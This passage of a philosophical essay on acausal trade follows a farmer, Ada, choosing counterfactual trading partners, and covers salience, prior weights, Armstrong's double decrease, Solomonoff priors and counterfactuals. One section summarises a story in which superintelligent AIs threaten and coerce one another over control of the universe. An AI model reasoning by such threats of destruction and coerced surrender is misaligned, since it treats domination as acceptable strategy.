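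Almost anything can stand out under some description, so it is hard to predict which description people use. Crawford discusses experiments by Rubinstein, Tversky and Heller in which one player hid a prize in one of four boxes, marked A, B, A and A in that order, and another looked for it. The second box has a different letter, and the first and last are at the ends. The third is the only box with neither distinction. Across the experiments, 37% of those hiding the prize and 46% of those looking for it chose the third box or its equivalent. These players had opposite aims, unlike Ada and Ben′, but the result shows that people can converge on an option because it seems inconspicuous.

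### Favouring the familiar

A trader who relies on salience tends to choose people from her own surroundings. This is partly justified, because familiar candidates are often the ones who would think of her. But an agent can be familiar to her without knowing or caring that anyone like her exists. An agent might even make itself conspicuous to attract trades, without intending to return anything.

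The opposite mistake is to overlook a good partner who doesn't come to mind. Ada may never think about distant landowners, or may dismiss them because she can't picture any of their faces. If their *d* is really 0.4, her expected return is 24 from S but only 16 from Ben′. She could correct this mistake by reasoning about landowners as a kind, without picturing any individual. Suppose she thinks this has a one in five chance of raising her estimate to 0.4, and that otherwise she would still choose Ben′. Considering S is then worth 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 to her on average, so she should do it if she values the effort required at less than that.

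## Choosing by probability: prior weight

Ada could choose candidates by how probable they are rather than by who comes to mind. If landowners who want travellers fed are much more common than near-duplicates of her own village, it seems a mistake to pass them over just because she can't picture them.

She could apply this idea by modeling only the most probable candidate, or by considering every candidate and weighting each by its probability.

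If she models only the most probable candidate in her table, she chooses S and gives her ten sacks to travellers. She gives up 10 for an expected return of 6, so she would have done better to keep the grain, and better still to give it to Ben.

### Probable partners who don't respond

S returns too little because its *d* is only 0.1, and weighting candidates by probability doesn't correct for this. If Ada multiplies each candidate's weight by the 20 units it could provide, she gets 60 for S, 20 for Ben′ and 10 for Cora′, so she still chooses S. Those figures would be right only if each candidate's behaviour depended entirely on hers.

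Hermits would be useless to Ada as partners if their *d* were zero, even if their class had a weight of 1,000. Treutlein proves a general version of this in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*. If the players' actions are independent, the only equilibria are those of ordinary game theory, even for players who would cooperate on evidence about one another. To allow for players who might not be correlated cooperators, he reduces each type's weight by the chance that its members aren't correlated cooperators.

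Ada therefore needs both *w* and *d*. A large weight can make up for a low *d*, as long as *d* isn't zero. With a *d* of 0.1, S would return more than Ada gives up if its weight were above 5, and would be a better choice than Ben′ if it were above 8. If all the candidates had the same *d* and offered the same benefit, the most probable one would be the best, and Ada could sensibly save effort by modelling only that one.

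But the rule can leave uncommon agents without a partner. Suppose half of all agents want towers, 30% want gardens and 20% want canals. Agents who want the same thing have nothing to trade, because they already work for the same goal. If everyone chooses the most common kind other than their own, the tower-lovers choose the garden-lovers, and the other two groups choose the tower-lovers. No one chooses the canal-lovers, so they build towers and get no canals in return.

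### Double decrease

*Acausal trade* introduces a model of agents in separate rooms, which shows how much a trade is worth when the partner might not exist. Armstrong assumes that the number of rooms is finite, though possibly large, and that a fair deal benefits both sides equally. He leaves out deals that agents might have made before they existed.

In the simplest case there are two agents in mirror-image situations. Each can raise the other's utility cheaply at first, but the cost grows. Once an agent has provided *x* units, providing a little more costs it *x* per unit. Providing *t* units therefore costs

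∫₀ᵗ *x* d*x* = *t*²/2

If both agents are certain to exist and reason in the same way, each can expect to receive one unit for every unit it gives. It should keep giving until it would lose more than 1 by giving the next unit. Each agent therefore loses 0.5 by giving 1 unit, receives 1 unit in return, and gains 0.5 overall.

Now suppose each agent thinks the other exists with probability *q*. Giving an extra unit then brings back only *q* units on average, so each agent stops when the marginal cost reaches *q*. It provides *q* units at a total cost of *q*²/2. The other agent exists and provides *q* units with probability *q*, so the expected return is *q*² and the expected net gain is *q*² − *q*²/2 = *q*²/2.

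| Probability that the other exists (*q*) | Units each provides | Cost | Expected return | Expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

Halving the probability cuts the gain to a quarter, because the partner is half as likely to exist and provides half as much if it does. Armstrong calls this the "double decrease". The agents are still right to cut back, because if both kept providing a full unit when *q* was 0.5, each would give up 0.5 for an expected return of 0.5 and gain nothing.

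Armstrong expects the same effect from anything else that makes a partner less reliable, such as uncertainty about what it wants or the chance that it defects or that negotiations fail. In the terms used for Ada, an agent can multiply *q* by the dependence it expects if the other agent exists. If both are 0.5, their product is 0.25 and the gain from giving falls to about 0.03.

The double decrease depends on how the resources needed rise with the benefit given. Ada makes a single gift of ten sacks, so she can't respond to doubt by giving a little less. If she thinks Ben′'s scenario is real with probability *q*, and counts only real scenarios, her gain is 16*q* − 10, which falls linearly with *q*. In Treutlein's models, gains fall roughly with the square of the probability if utility is the square root of the resources spent, but more slowly if utility is the logarithm of those resources.

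### Several partners at once

A discussion under Armstrong's post covers the case of three agents. If each can help the other two separately, on the same terms as before, it provides 1 unit to each and gives up 0.5 each time. It receives 2 units, for a net gain of 1. With *n* other agents who certainly exist, each agent's net gain is *n*/2, so losing half of them only halves its gain.

The double decrease reappears if agents can help several others at once more efficiently than one at a time. In an extreme case, one act might raise every other agent's utility by *t* at a total cost of *t*²/2. If all *n* + 1 agents do this, each receives *nt*. Each should give until its marginal cost reaches *n*, for a net gain of *n*²/2, which is 0.5 with one other agent and 2 with two others.

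Costs also determine whether a trader should spread her help or concentrate it. Suppose two candidates exist with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and each would respond to help in the same way. If the cost of helping one doesn't affect the cost of helping the other, the trader should give them 0.6 and 0.3 units respectively, in proportion to their probabilities. Her expected gain is 0.18 + 0.045 = 0.225.

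If she draws on a single supply, her loss depends on the total she gives, so the next unit adds the same loss whoever receives it. She should therefore give every unit to the more probable candidate, for a gain of 0.18. Ada's sacks are also a single supply, which is why giving them all to Ben brought a higher expected return than dividing them.

When the costs are separate, many improbable partners can be worth more than one who certainly exists. With 200 candidates who each exist with probability 0.1, the expected gain is 200 × 0.005 = 1, twice the gain from a partner who certainly exists. Armstrong thought there might be enough possible agents for a lot of acausal trade to happen despite the guesswork. He also warned traders to remember their own biases, since they know these partners only by imagining them.

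### Belief and physical measure

Ada's prior weights could be credences, meaning her degrees of belief, or physical measures, which reflect how common each kind of agent is. The two can differ. If the lots gave Cora's family half the chance that Ada's family had, a credence from before the draw gives Cora′'s scenario a relative weight of 0.5. But if no such village exists anywhere else, the physical measure of that scenario is zero.

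Ada can also be uncertain about physical measure. If she thinks the scenarios in S are equally likely to have the same measure as her own scenario or five times as much, their average weight relative to hers is 3.

Physical measure has the advantage of being the same for everybody, so two traders who knew it would agree. But an infinite universe might have no definite proportions. Armstrong assumes a finite number of rooms because it is unclear how to rank infinitely many disconnected pieces of a world.

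For example, suppose there are infinitely many owners of the kind in S and infinitely many people like Ben′. If Ada lists three owners, then one person like Ben′, and repeats this forever, owners make up three quarters of her list. If she instead repeats one owner, then three people like Ben′, she can include exactly the same people, but owners make up one quarter. She could avoid this by counting everyone within a growing region of space, but separate universes have no common region.

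### Weights from program length

Ada could also set weights without observing anybody, by giving more weight to whatever is simpler to describe. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, explains the best-known way to do this, named after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff.

The method starts with a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Someone writes each hypothesis as a string of zeros and ones. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that makes the machine print it. The Solomonoff prior then gives a string *b* the weight

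Σ 2^(−length of *p*)

where the sum covers every program *p* that makes the machine print a string starting with *b*, leaving out programs that merely add bits to a shorter one that already does so. Roughly, this is the probability that the machine would print *b* if someone tossed a coin to choose each bit of its program. A string gets more weight if a shorter program can produce it, or if more programs can. Each extra bit halves a program's contribution, so a 100-bit program contributes 1,024 times as much as a 110-bit one.

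To apply this to candidates, Ada would have to describe each agent as well as its world. A short program could generate every computable world in turn, including those that contain Ben′, S and Cora′. Ben′ gets a weight of his own only if the description also picks him out. An agent gets a high weight if a simple description picks it out, or if agents like it appear in many places in a simple world.

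This universal prior may look like a good basis for trade between agents who share no culture, because they could all calculate the same weights without observing one another. It also gives some weight to every candidate that a program can describe, including candidates like Pascal's mugger, which have tiny probabilities and enormous stakes.

### How the choice of language changes the ranking

A program's length depends on the programming language. In Neth's example, a Python program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones forever. But someone could design a language in which printing ten zeros and then ones is a basic instruction, which would make the second program shorter.

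Neth connects this to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about emeralds. An emerald is "grue" if someone has observed it and it is green, or if nobody has observed it yet and it is blue. Every emerald seen so far has been both green and grue. People expect the next one to be green because green seems simpler than grue, but green might not be simpler in a language with a basic word for grue.

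The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of language can matter. A program written in one language can run on a machine that uses another if a translating program is placed in front of it. The translator has a fixed length, so changing languages adds at most that many bits to any string's complexity. But *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) points out that an additive constant in length becomes a multiplicative constant in weight, so a 10-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of up to 1,024.

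If one candidate has a shorter description than another in one language, it is sure to have a shorter description in a second language only if the difference exceeds the combined length of the two translators, one for each direction. Suppose each translator is 10 bits long, and one candidate's description is 5 bits shorter than another's in Ada's language. That candidate has about 32 times the other's prior weight. In another language, its description could be up to 15 bits longer than the other's, which would give it about 1/32,768 of the other's weight.

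Ada's choice could change with a much smaller shift. S has three times the weight of Ben′, which corresponds to a description about 1.6 bits shorter. If the description of S were one bit shorter, its weight would be 6 and its expected return 12, which is more than Ada gives up. If it were two bits shorter, its weight would be 12 and its expected return 24, and S would overtake Ben′.

Opinions differ on how large the constants are. According to *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, complexity is nearly independent of the machine, and the constant has a reasonable size for reasonable machines. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) recounts that the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov expected complexity estimates from different reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. He thought this made the complexity of *War and Peace* practically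 unique.

A difference of a hundred bits changes a candidate's weight by a factor of about 10³⁰, so Kolmogorov's estimate shouldn't reassure a trader, even though a hundred bits hardly matter in the description of a long novel. Delahaye and Zenil (2008), in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity*, also say that the possible constants vary so widely that they play a major role in practice.

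The problem is less serious for trades between neighbours. Most of the description of Ada's village also describes the village where Ben′ owns the land. A language that makes this shared part longer adds the same number of bits to both descriptions, so their relative weight stays the same. The choice of language affects their relative weight only through the part that differs, and most languages would describe "Ada inherited the land" and "Ben inherited the land" at similar length. The descriptions of Ada's village and of a triangle-maker's universe have much less in common, so their relative weight can change enormously from one language to another.

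### Attempts to remove the dependence on language

Defenders of universal priors say that the choice of language matters less as evidence accumulates. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that the choice is a problem only for short sequences of data. Someone predicting a short sequence can put existing knowledge, perhaps even all of science, in front of it, and the prediction then hardly depends on the language. Neth explains that any two Solomonoff priors almost surely converge on the same predictions as they are updated on more of the same data.

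This helps traders much less than it helps scientists, because scientists can look at the same data. Ada and an agent in another universe see different data, and neither sees whether the other responds. Evidence about her own world can improve Ada's estimates, but it doesn't bring the other agent's estimates closer to hers unless that agent has similar evidence.

Nobody can calculate a Solomonoff prior exactly, because no general method can find the shortest program for every string. A trader could approximate it, for example by stopping the search after a fixed time. But Neth argues that different approximations may never converge, using a proof by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable rule that assigns probabilities to the next digit in a sequence, Putnam constructs a sequence by working out which digit the rule predicts at each step and writing the other one. The rule never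 gives the correct digit a probability above one half, so the probability it gives the whole sequence shrinks to zero, even though a program could produce that sequence.

Two approximations can rule out different sequences. They may then disagree forever, and their disagreement might even grow as they are updated on the same evidence. If Ada's approximation gives a candidate's world zero weight, no return could make that candidate worth helping, even if the candidate's approximation gives Ada's world a high weight.

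The language also matters more for choosing actions than for predicting. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that changing the language adds only a limited number of errors when someone uses a universal prior to predict a computable sequence. They show that no such guarantee exists for AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under a universal prior.

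Leike and Hutter's "dogmatic prior" puts most of its weight on a world that looks normal as long as the agent follows a certain policy, but gives zero reward forever if the agent ever departs from it. With rewards between 0 and 1, they can construct such a prior for any policy that a program can carry out, and the agent will keep to that policy as long as it expects a reward above 0.01. Because the agent never departs from the policy, it never finds out whether the threat is real.

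A trader's prior can go uncorrected in a similar way. If Ada's prior puts great weight on owners who punish anyone who doesn't feed travellers, she may feed travellers all her life. Even if she stopped, she wouldn't see any punishment that happened in another scenario.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers ruling out such priors as unnatural by requiring that the chosen machine and a reference machine can each run the other's programs with only a short translator. This still leaves open which reference machine to use.

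Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to avoid choosing a machine by weighting the machines themselves. He imagined universal computers emulating one another at random. If each computer appeared with a stable long-run frequency, the ones that are hard to emulate would be rare, and the frequencies would provide weights that didn't depend on the choice of machine. But he proved that no such stable distribution exists for the set of all computers. He also argued that every other attempt to remove the dependence on a chosen machine must fail, though restricting the set of computers might reduce it.

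Agents who want to use a universal prior therefore still have to settle on a language, or on languages close enough to give similar weights. They would need something like a focal point to do this, and agents in different universes may not have one.

### Evidence that partners don't have

Agents in other rooms may know how often life evolves and may have run some simulations. But as Armstrong emphasises, an unusual trader can't get more trade from them by telling them she exists.

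Suppose agents of Ada's kind are either extremely rare, occupying one room in a billion, or fairly common, occupying one in a hundred. Before considering her own existence, Ada gives the first possibility a 99% probability and the second 1%. She then takes into account that an agent of this kind occupies her own room. This is ten million times as probable if such agents are common, so she becomes almost certain that they are, and she now expects them in about 1% of rooms. An outsider with the same starting beliefs expects them in only about 0.01%.

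According to *Acausal trade*, only agents of the same kind can make this update, so an unusual agent will not trade much with anyone else. Even agents of the same kind can gain from trade only if they want different things. Two left-handed farmers might trade grain for wine, but two agents who both want only triangles have nothing to offer each other.

A trader should therefore consider how much weight a candidate gives her as well as how much she gives the candidate. If the owners in S use the same weights as Ada, and also give up 10 to provide something worth 20, her scenario has a third of the weight of theirs. Even if *d* were 1, they could expect a return of about 6.7 for the 10 they gave up, so they have no reason to help her. Ada's scenario has twice the weight of Cora′'s, so Cora′ could gain from a trade with Ada if *d* were above 0.25, but Ada couldn't gain from it at any *d*.

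On these terms, a trade can benefit both sides only if the candidate's relative weight is between 0.5 and 2. Of Ada's three candidates, only Ben′ falls in that range. Choosing the most probable candidate is especially unreliable because the more weight a candidate has relative to the trader, the less reason it has to help her.

They could still agree on different terms. Suppose the owners in S could do smaller favours, each worth twice what they give up to do it. If *d* were 1, a favour that meant giving up 5 would be worth 10 to Ada before weighting and 30 after, in return for the 10 she gives up. The owners would receive about 6.7 for their 5, so both sides would gain. But they would have to settle on the size of the favour without communicating.

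An unusual agent also has less reason to cooperate. Armstrong imagines that all humans want the same thing, and that the person who will decide what humanity does happens to reason differently from everyone else. Distant agents will predict humanity's behaviour from how humans usually reason, so this person's decision doesn't affect how they treat humanity. This makes *d* zero, so the person can refuse to trade without losing anything. If the person's goals are unusual too, cooperation offers them even less.

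Humanity can't exploit this deliberately by choosing someone unusual to make the decision, because distant agents could expect that if people generally did it. Armstrong also thinks that if every existing agent is unusual enough and their goals are different enough, there may be no acausal trade.

### Traders with different priors

Ada and Ben′ might both calculate correctly and still fail to choose each other. Suppose Ben′ faces a table like Ada's, with Ada in the place of Ben′, but uses a language in which the description of S is two bits shorter. He expects a return of 24 from S and 16 from Ada, so he feeds travellers. Ada expects 16 from Ben′ and 6 from S, so she gives her grain to Ben and gets nothing in return.

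If two agents' weights differed only because they had seen different evidence, they could go back to what each would have believed without it. But this doesn't help if they use different languages or different ways of measuring infinite sets. Treutlein's model assumes that the players share a prior, and he warns that dropping this assumption could reduce the gains from trade or break the analysis completely.

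Ada therefore also needs to estimate which prior Ben′ uses. Suppose *d* is 0.8 if his prior leads him to consider her a worthwhile partner, and zero if it doesn't. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that it does, *d* is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and her expected return is 11.2. At 60%, her expected return is 9.6, less than the 10 she gives up. Even if she is certain of her own weights, she should give Ben the grain only if she is more than 62.5% confident that Ben′ has such a prior.

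## Choosing by connection to actual history

Ada and Cora′ could use different priors and still agree about the draw, because it took place sixty years ago, before their scenarios separated, and both grew up hearing about it. So Ada might favour candidates with some connection to what actually happened over those who are only easy to picture or common.

No philosopher or forum writer seems to have defended historical influence as a rule for choosing acausal partners. Anyone who wants such a rule has to reconstruct it from a short story about two AIs and from work on how to interpret statements about what would have happened, what a common ancestor would want, and what people owe to whoever created them. These sources suggest different kinds of connection: the candidate's scenario might have split from the actual one at a real event, or the candidate might have helped to produce the trader,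 or might simply have come first.

### Scenarios that branch from a real event

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the standard account of statements about what would have happened. According to *Counterfactuals without Possible Worlds*, the account is roughly that "if A had been the case, C would have been the case" is true if C is true in the closest worlds where A is true. So "If the lots had fallen the other way, Cora would own the land" is true if she owns it in the closest worlds where the lots fell the other way.

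Which worlds count as close depends on the context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) discusses an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine, in which Caesar is in charge during the Korean War. It can be right to say that he would have used the atom bomb or that he would have used catapults, depending on whether the conversation is about his brutality or his weapons.

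In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, Lewis (1979) observed that people usually hold the past fixed when they reason about counterfactuals. Suppose Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday. If Jim asked for help today, Jack would refuse, because he is still furious. But someone could argue that Jim is too proud to ask after a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have been no quarrel and Jack would help. Lewis called this back-tracking. He thought people can be talked into it but soon return to the usual reading.

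On that reading, the closest world matches actual history until shortly before the event in question. It then differs no more than it has to for the event to happen, and afterwards develops according to the actual laws of nature. Lewis thought this description worked well for ordinary cases but was too narrow to be a general theory. It doesn't cover "if kangaroos had no tails", for example, because that isn't about a particular time.

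A general theory has to specify what makes one world closer than another, and everyday similarity is the wrong standard. The philosopher Kit Fine raised this problem using the statement that if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war. Most people would accept the statement if they knew the button worked. But a world with a nuclear war is very unlike the actual one, while a world where a tiny miracle stops the signal in the wire could go on much as before. *Counterfactuals and temporal direction* explains that Lewis's theory therefore seems to make the statement false.

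Lewis replied by ranking the ways worlds can differ. It matters most to avoid large, widespread violations of the actual laws, then to maximize the region in which the two worlds match perfectly, and then to avoid small, local violations. Approximate similarity matters little or not at all, even in things people care about a lot. The world with the failed signal requires an extra small miracle, and it still doesn't match the actual world perfectly, because Nixon remembers pressing the button and has left a fingerprint on it. Removing every such trace would take a large miracle. The world with the war is therefore closer. Pruss (2003) argues in *David Lewis’s Counterfactual Arrow of Time* that Lewis's reply to Fine succeeds in some special cases but fails in others.

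### Which event to start from

If Ada asks who would have had the land if the lots had fallen the other way, the answer is Cora. But that answer depends on her asking about the draw. If she instead asks for the closest world in which Cora owns the land today, she should get one that matches her own until last week, when a confused clerk put Cora's name on the deeds. That world matches hers for sixty years longer than the one in which the draw went differently. If she asks for the closest world other than her own, without supposing anything else, it will differ from hers only in some small detail, such as the position of a leaf.

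Ada's trading partner depends on which past event she treats as the fork. Suppose the village drew lots only because its last landowner had died of a fever thirty years earlier. If she had recovered, her great-granddaughter Mara would own the land now. Suppose also that Ada's father nearly left the land to her cousin Mark twenty years ago. Ada then trades with Cora′ if she starts from the draw, with Mara′ if she starts from the fever, and with Mark′ if she starts from the will. Each of them wants a different person to have the sacks. Even a single event can leave several possible partners, since if nine families had drawn lots, Ada would have eight losing families to consider.

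She could start from the draw because it is the event everyone in the village remembers, but then she is choosing by salience. She could instead start from the most recent event that affected who owned the land. That rule would lead her to Mark′ and him to her, but it wouldn't give her any reason to expect something from him. Lewis's ranking compares scenarios by how well their laws of nature and particular facts match the actual ones, so a scenario can be very close even if everyone in it is a miser, and a generous landlord may live in a much more distant one.

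Causal decision theorists also use the usual reading of counterfactuals to explain why they refuse to trade. They ask what would happen if Ada gave Cora the sacks, holding fixed everything that Ada can't affect, including what Cora′ does. To conclude that Cora′ would give too, Ada has to reason more like the person who doubted that Jim and Jack had quarrelled. She has to infer that if she gave, her upbringing must have led her to give, and that Cora′ probably had a similar upbringing. Ada can consistently use the usual reading to identify Cora′ and this other kind of reasoning to estimate the dependence *d*, but the closeness of Cora′'s scenario doesn't support her estimate of *d*.

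A fork gives the two sides a shared past, so Cora′ knows that Ada's village drew lots and could work out roughly how things would have gone if her family had lost. The distant landowners in S have no way to know that the draw ever happened.

The advantage is smaller for older forks. If Ada and Cora are both under sixty, neither had been born when the lots were drawn. A different result would probably have changed who married whom and when their children were born, so Cora′'s scenario might contain nobody much like Ada. Ada's table leaves this out because she assumed Ada′ would exist to receive the help.

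### What a common ancestor would want

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, imagines mystical brands, each of which compels its bearers to cooperate with one another but not necessarily with bearers of other brands. Armstrong says that, from a causal point of view, an agent offered such brands clearly shouldn't accept them. But if she and the other agents had a common ancestor, the ancestor would want them all to take every brand they could get.

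In the grain trade, for example, two descendants who each give up 1 to provide 10 gain 18 between them. An ancestor who cares about both equally, and can't tell which of them will do well, would want both to give. Anyone who lived in the village before the draw was in this position, because they belong to the history of both scenarios. A grandmother with relatives in both families had a reason to want whichever family won to look after the other.

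Armstrong thinks that people who can commit themselves in advance can achieve the same cooperation without a mystical brand, which nobody can get. He defines a linking as a restriction on the joint decisions that two agents could reach. A linking is self-confirming if both agents make it true by believing it. For example, two identical prisoners who believe they will decide alike both cooperate, which makes their belief true. If they believe they will decide differently, both defect, so their belief is false. An agent who follows Armstrong's theory implements a self-confirming linking with any agent who would do the same. Armstrong leaves open how agents who aren't identical should divide the gains.

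The grandmother matters to the trade only if she affected how both women decide. Her wishes aren't themselves a reason to trade, though Ada might follow them out of family loyalty. But the grandmother may have taught her children to help whichever family lost, and they may have taught theirs. Ada's choice would then be evidence about Cora′'s. An evidential decision theorist would find that sufficient, but a functional decision theorist would want the women to have inherited a way of reasoning, not just an inclination to help.

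Even then, the common ancestor isn't a reason to choose Cora′ in particular. If the grandmother was also related to Ben, Mark and Mara, she would have wanted Ada to cooperate with all of their counterparts. The further back Ada looks, the more candidates share an ancestor with her.

### Creators who predicted their creations

A creator has a more direct connection to the trader than an ancestor who merely hoped for the best. The LessWrong post *You're in Newcomb's Box* describes two boxes that each hold $100. The player may take both or only box B. Omega tells her that a god called Prometheus created only the human embryos he expected to grow up to take only box B. His predictions were very good but not perfect.

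Suppose Prometheus was right 99% of the time, and that the player values existing and taking one box at *V* dollars. To someone who didn't yet know whether he would create her, being disposed to take one box is worth 0.99*V*, and being disposed to take both is worth 0.01(*V* + 100). One-boxing is better if *V* is more than about $1.02. But the player already exists when she hears the offer, and she can get another $100 by taking both.

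The choice resembles counterfactual mugging, with existence as the reward. The commenter Aris Katsaris proposed a version in which honouring the creator requires a much greater sacrifice. He imagined that Prometheus created only people he expected to choose horrible self-mutilation over a million dollars. Katsaris would take the money. If the predictions were 99.99% accurate, there might be 10,000 people who chose mutilation for every one like him, but he already knew which kind of person he was.

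The post then replaces Prometheus with Azathoth, its name for evolution by natural selection. People exist because their ancestors had children, so it might seem that anyone who would take one box should also try to have as many descendants as possible, even by behaving appallingly. The writer didn't accept this conclusion and asked readers to refute the argument.

Several commenters objected that evolution doesn't predict anybody. The writer replied that a predictor needn't think. For example, the million dollars in Newcomb's problem could depend on what the most similar past player did, and taking one box would still seem sensible. Another commenter then worked out what happens if the player's parents take the place of that past player. Suppose her choice matches theirs 95% of the time, whichever choice she makes. If she doesn't know what they chose, she can expect $950,000 from taking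 one box and $51,000 from taking both. But she must know that her parents had children, which in the analogy means they took one box. The million is therefore there, and she gets $1,001,000 by taking both.

An updateless theorist would set that knowledge aside, but she would still need some reason to think her ancestors' choices depended on the reasoning she is using now. One commenter compared the problem to the smoking lesion, because a gene that makes someone less inclined to have children also makes it less likely that she was ever born. Another thought it was closer to Newcomb's problem if the gene affects the final decision and not just an urge. Neither comparison helps much if the ancestors never considered the question, and one reader pointed out that none of them had heard of counterfactual trade. That reader would have taken the argument very seriously on a planet where conditions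 had stayed the same for an enormous number of generations.

Evolution did more to produce Ada than anyone in her village did, but it has no model of her and no wishes she could satisfy in return. So helping to produce someone isn't enough to qualify as a trading partner. Parents are better candidates. The writer noted that some parents are justifiably confident about how a child will turn out, and wouldn't have had the child otherwise. If Ada's mother had a daughter only because she expected her to keep the farm, she predicted Ada and acted on the prediction. But her mother has already acted, so Ada has a reason to repay her through trade only if Ada ignores the fact that she herself exists.

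### Debts to the dead

People who have died cannot respond, but they lack some of the drawbacks of counterfactual candidates. They certainly existed, and they often left good evidence of what they wanted. For example, one commenter on *What we owe the past* said that past people would not have wanted anyone to dynamite Hagia Sophia.

In *What we owe the past*, Chen (2022) argues that the living have obligations to people in the past. He imagines a conservationist whose grandchildren spend his trust fund replacing nearly every species on Earth with a few cute ones, such as puppies and kittens. Chen also applies the idea to his own life. At 17 he committed to attending Catholic mass every week. At 27 he had a more complicated relationship with the church but still went almost every week, partly because he wanted his 37-year-old self to respect the commitments he was making then.

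Someone who gave Chen feedback suggested that this is acausal trade between the stages of a person's life. Each stage keeps the promises of earlier stages, up to a point, so that later stages will keep its own. Chen loved the idea but hesitated to use the term. A commenter doubted that past people would qualify as partners, because superrationality is such a recent idea, and suggested that it may be less a trade than a commitment that people hope will bind future generations too.

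The commenter seems to be right. Chen at 27 can't expect anything more from Chen at 17. The benefit he hopes for will come from Chen at 37, who can remember whether he went to mass. A participant in *Who's afraid of acausal trades* made a similar distinction about an example in which one civilisation leaves apples for another. The example seems reasonable partly because someone will eventually check whether the apples are there. The participant was most sceptical of trades that are acausal "in both directions". Chen's arrangement can work through memory and habit, so it doesn't need acausal trade.

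Another commenter called his younger self less wise and less ethical, and treated that self's opinions only as evidence about what to do. He made an exception for promises. Before breaking one, he would ask whether his younger self would still have made it knowing what he knows now.

If Ada's grandfather promised before the draw that the winners would help the losers, she may owe Cora something. Unlike a reason to trade, this obligation would remain even if Ada learned that Cora′ would have kept all her grain.

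### Deferring to whoever came first

In Scott Alexander's story *The Demiurge's Older Brother* (2017, first published about five years earlier), an AI makes a deal with one that may be older. The new AI, 9-tsiak, wakes in a universe 12.8 billion years old and concludes that it is almost certainly not the first superintelligence. An older one would have more resources and could destroy it, so 9-tsiak simulates the older AI to negotiate a surrender in advance.

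The simulated AI is frightened too. When it first woke, it also thought it was probably not the oldest. It describes two star systems a thousand light years apart, each of which might produce a superintelligence before learning of the other's. Each AI would have about an even chance of being the weaker one, so both do better if the stronger agrees to protect the weaker one's values, either by combining their goals or by leaving the weaker one a star system of its own.

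How much an agent gains from a deal that guarantees it half a universe depends on what it wants. The commenter aphyer pointed out that an agent whose utility is proportional to the number of paperclips would prefer a 50.001% chance of a whole universe of paperclips to the certainty of half a universe. If an agent's utility is instead the square root of the share it controls, half a universe gives it a utility of about 0.71, while an even chance of a whole one gives it an expected utility of 0.5, so it should accept the deal.

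Armstrong objected that the story isn't strictly about acausal trade, because 9-tsiak is trying to estimate how other AIs will behave when it meets them. The older AI matters because it may arrive with a bigger arsenal. If it could never affect 9-tsiak, being a billion years older would give it no advantage in the negotiation. If the two were in separate universes with no common measure of time, there might be no fact about which came first.

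The older AI then asks 9-tsiak to spare any civilisation that might later create another superintelligence, in case the older AI is itself one that doesn't exist yet. 9-tsiak answers that "nonexistent beings hold no leverage". The older AI replies that, if it does exist, it will destroy any superintelligence that hasn't made this promise, and 9-tsiak gives in. Much later, an AI on Earth tells a man that it is the reason aliens never colonised the planet, even though the AI is only sixty years old.

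A commenter called Loquat objected, much as Armstrong did to pre-existence deals, that an AI considering the promise already exists. It could make peace with the AIs it meets and still conquer any civilisation that hasn't built an AI. Punishing an AI that had done this would take a lot of resources, and the punisher might lose the war. Like the original deal, the promise works best between rivals who may really meet.

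### Trade, debt and evidence

Once Ada has settled on the draw, she would choose Cora′ based on connection to actual history. In the table, Cora′ has an expected return of 5, half of what Ada would give up. A stronger historical connection could raise that return only if it raised *d*.

Ada's estimate of *d* probably already includes some history. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that Cora′ grew up with the same rule about helping the losing family. The dependence between their choices is 0.8 if she did and 0.05 if she didn't, so *d* is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.5, as in the table. If Ada found an old letter that convinced her both families taught the rule, *d* would rise to 0.8 and the expected return to 8, still less than 10. As with salience, adding a separate bonus for the shared past would count it twice.

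A debt works differently, and it can even conflict with the reason to trade. Suppose Ada discovers that her grandfather marked the lots, so that Cora's family had only one chance in twenty of winning. Most people would think that Ada now owes Cora more than before. But the prior weight of the scenario in which Cora′ inherits falls from 0.5 to about 0.05, so with *d* at 0.5 the expected return from trading falls from 5 to about 0.5. Worse cheating would strengthen Cora's claim to the grain while weakening Ada's reason to trade with Cora′.

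## Candidates that would gain from being chosen

Nobody can change how the lots fell, but a candidate or its friends might be able to change other things that Ada considers. Someone gains by coming to mind if Ada deals with whoever comes to mind, or by becoming common if she deals with whoever is most common.

A counterfactual agent can influence Ada's choice only by becoming the kind of agent she would choose if she predicted it correctly, because it can't speak to her. It therefore has to predict how she chooses, and she has to predict what it has done to suit her. People in Ada's own village can influence her more easily because they can talk to her directly, on behalf of candidates who know nothing about it.

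### Telling a vivid story

Suppose a traveller called Ivo wants the ten sacks. He tells Ada about a world where she walks hungry from farm to farm while he owns a warm kitchen. He describes the dog by the stove and the snow on her boots. Ivo′ now comes to Ada's mind faster than Ben′ does.

Ivo only had to predict what kind of story Ada would remember, but his story changes Ada, not Ivo′. Cotton-Barratt required each scenario to be salient from the other, and nobody has told Ivo′ about Ada. If Ivo′ has a 0.05 probability of thinking of her, and the dependence between their choices is 0.8 when he does, *d* is only 0.04. With a prior weight of 1 and a benefit of 20, her expected return on her ten sacks is 0.8.

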